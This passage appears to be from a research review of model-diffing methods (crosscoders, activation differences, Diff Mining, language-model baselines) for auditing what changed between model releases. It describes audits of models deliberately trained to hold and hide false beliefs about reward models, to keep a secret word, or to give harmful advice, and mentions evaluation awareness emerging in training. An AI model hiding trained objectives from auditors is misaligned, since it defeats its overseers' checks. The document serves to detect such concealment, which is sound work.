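Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a latent belongs to only one model by transferring its direction to the other model through a fitted linear map and steering with it. They counted the latent as exclusive if the two models behaved differently. All the latents described here got the maximum score. But a transferred direction can also fail because the map is poor, as Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction did when the map was fitted only on school mathematics. A map fitted on text with little Chinese politics might fail on the Chinese latent even if Llama has a matching direction. Adding text about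 Chinese politics to the fitting data would test this.

The method seems less suitable for routine updates. In preliminary comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating the latents that differed between base and fine-tuned models.

### Differences in activations

If the new release is a fine-tuned version of the old one, the two models share coordinates, so an auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words by inserting them into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and also used them as steering vectors. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translated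 words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes when asked for an unrelated joke.

To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. The models' training covered false facts, harmful advice, a secret word, and a preference for cats. A second language model graded the agent's answers.

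| Agent | Broad objective identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage, but the models were unusually easy to interpret. Each had trained on one narrow subject, and Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent reliably identified the objective. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A commercial release that combines many kinds of training is probably closer to the last two cases.

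### Differences in next-token scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it subtracts the old model's score for every possible next token from the new model's, and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, even where it would never write the word.

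A method that requires only the two models' next-token scores found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, including mixtures with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. However, both models must use the same tokenizer.

Kocher and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing exercise. Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most boosted tokens included words related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Words related to other beliefs appeared only with different texts. For example, words for colours appeared when the texts included Spanish, because one belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers.

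The figure of a third may overstate how much an auditor would learn. "Chocolate" is a useful clue, but the matches also include "math" and "Tech", which suggest a belief only to someone who already has the list. Matching the same tokens against 52 made-up beliefs would show how often such matches occur by chance.

### Comparing the answers with a language model

All these methods require access to activations or next-token scores. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used only the text that two models wrote in response to the same 1,000 user prompts. Their baseline uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. They compared this with a dictionary-based method and tested the hypotheses from both on 500 new prompts.

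The two methods' hypotheses applied about equally often and identified the correct model about equally well. Both methods found that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful financial advice, but only the baseline detected that the model's answers had shrunk, from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Both also found an increase in tables between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting, with tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The baseline described the newer version as using tables to organise information, while the dictionary method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

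The dictionary in this comparison belonged to a separate model that read the answers, so neither method had access to the audited models' activations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a language model can replace a dictionary built on the audited model. Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

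The four methods use very different amounts of text:

| Method | Compares | Text | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model baseline | Answers | 1,000 prompts | None |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores | 30 tokens from each of 1,000 texts | Same tokenizer |
| Activation differences | Activations | 5 tokens from each of 10,000 texts | One model fine-tuned from the other |
| Crosscoder with reserved latents | Activations | 100 million pairs of tokens | Matched text positions |

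An auditor could reasonably start with the baseline and Diff Mining, and train a crosscoder only when the models are unrelated or they have reason to suspect a difference that doesn't show in the models' outputs.

### What developers disclose

There is almost no public information about whether developers carry probes or dictionaries from one release to the next. The clearest statement, in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), concerns two versions of the same model. The team made the dictionaries for Gemma 3's chat models by fine-tuning the base models' dictionaries on the chat models' own answers. They report that this sped up training and made the two sets directly comparable. But they trained the base dictionaries for Gemma 3 from random weights instead of adapting those for Gemma 2.

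Anthropic has used model diffing in at least one audit, that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the model's 2025 system card describes using it to track how awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. Kocher and colleagues cite a section of the same card on amplifying differences in next-token scores. Neither paper mentions reusing a probe or dictionary from an earlier Claude model.

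None of these documents gives a failure rate or repair cost for tools that a developer reused on its own later releases. Anyone filling in the cost formula has to rely on experiments such as Duan's, with small open models.
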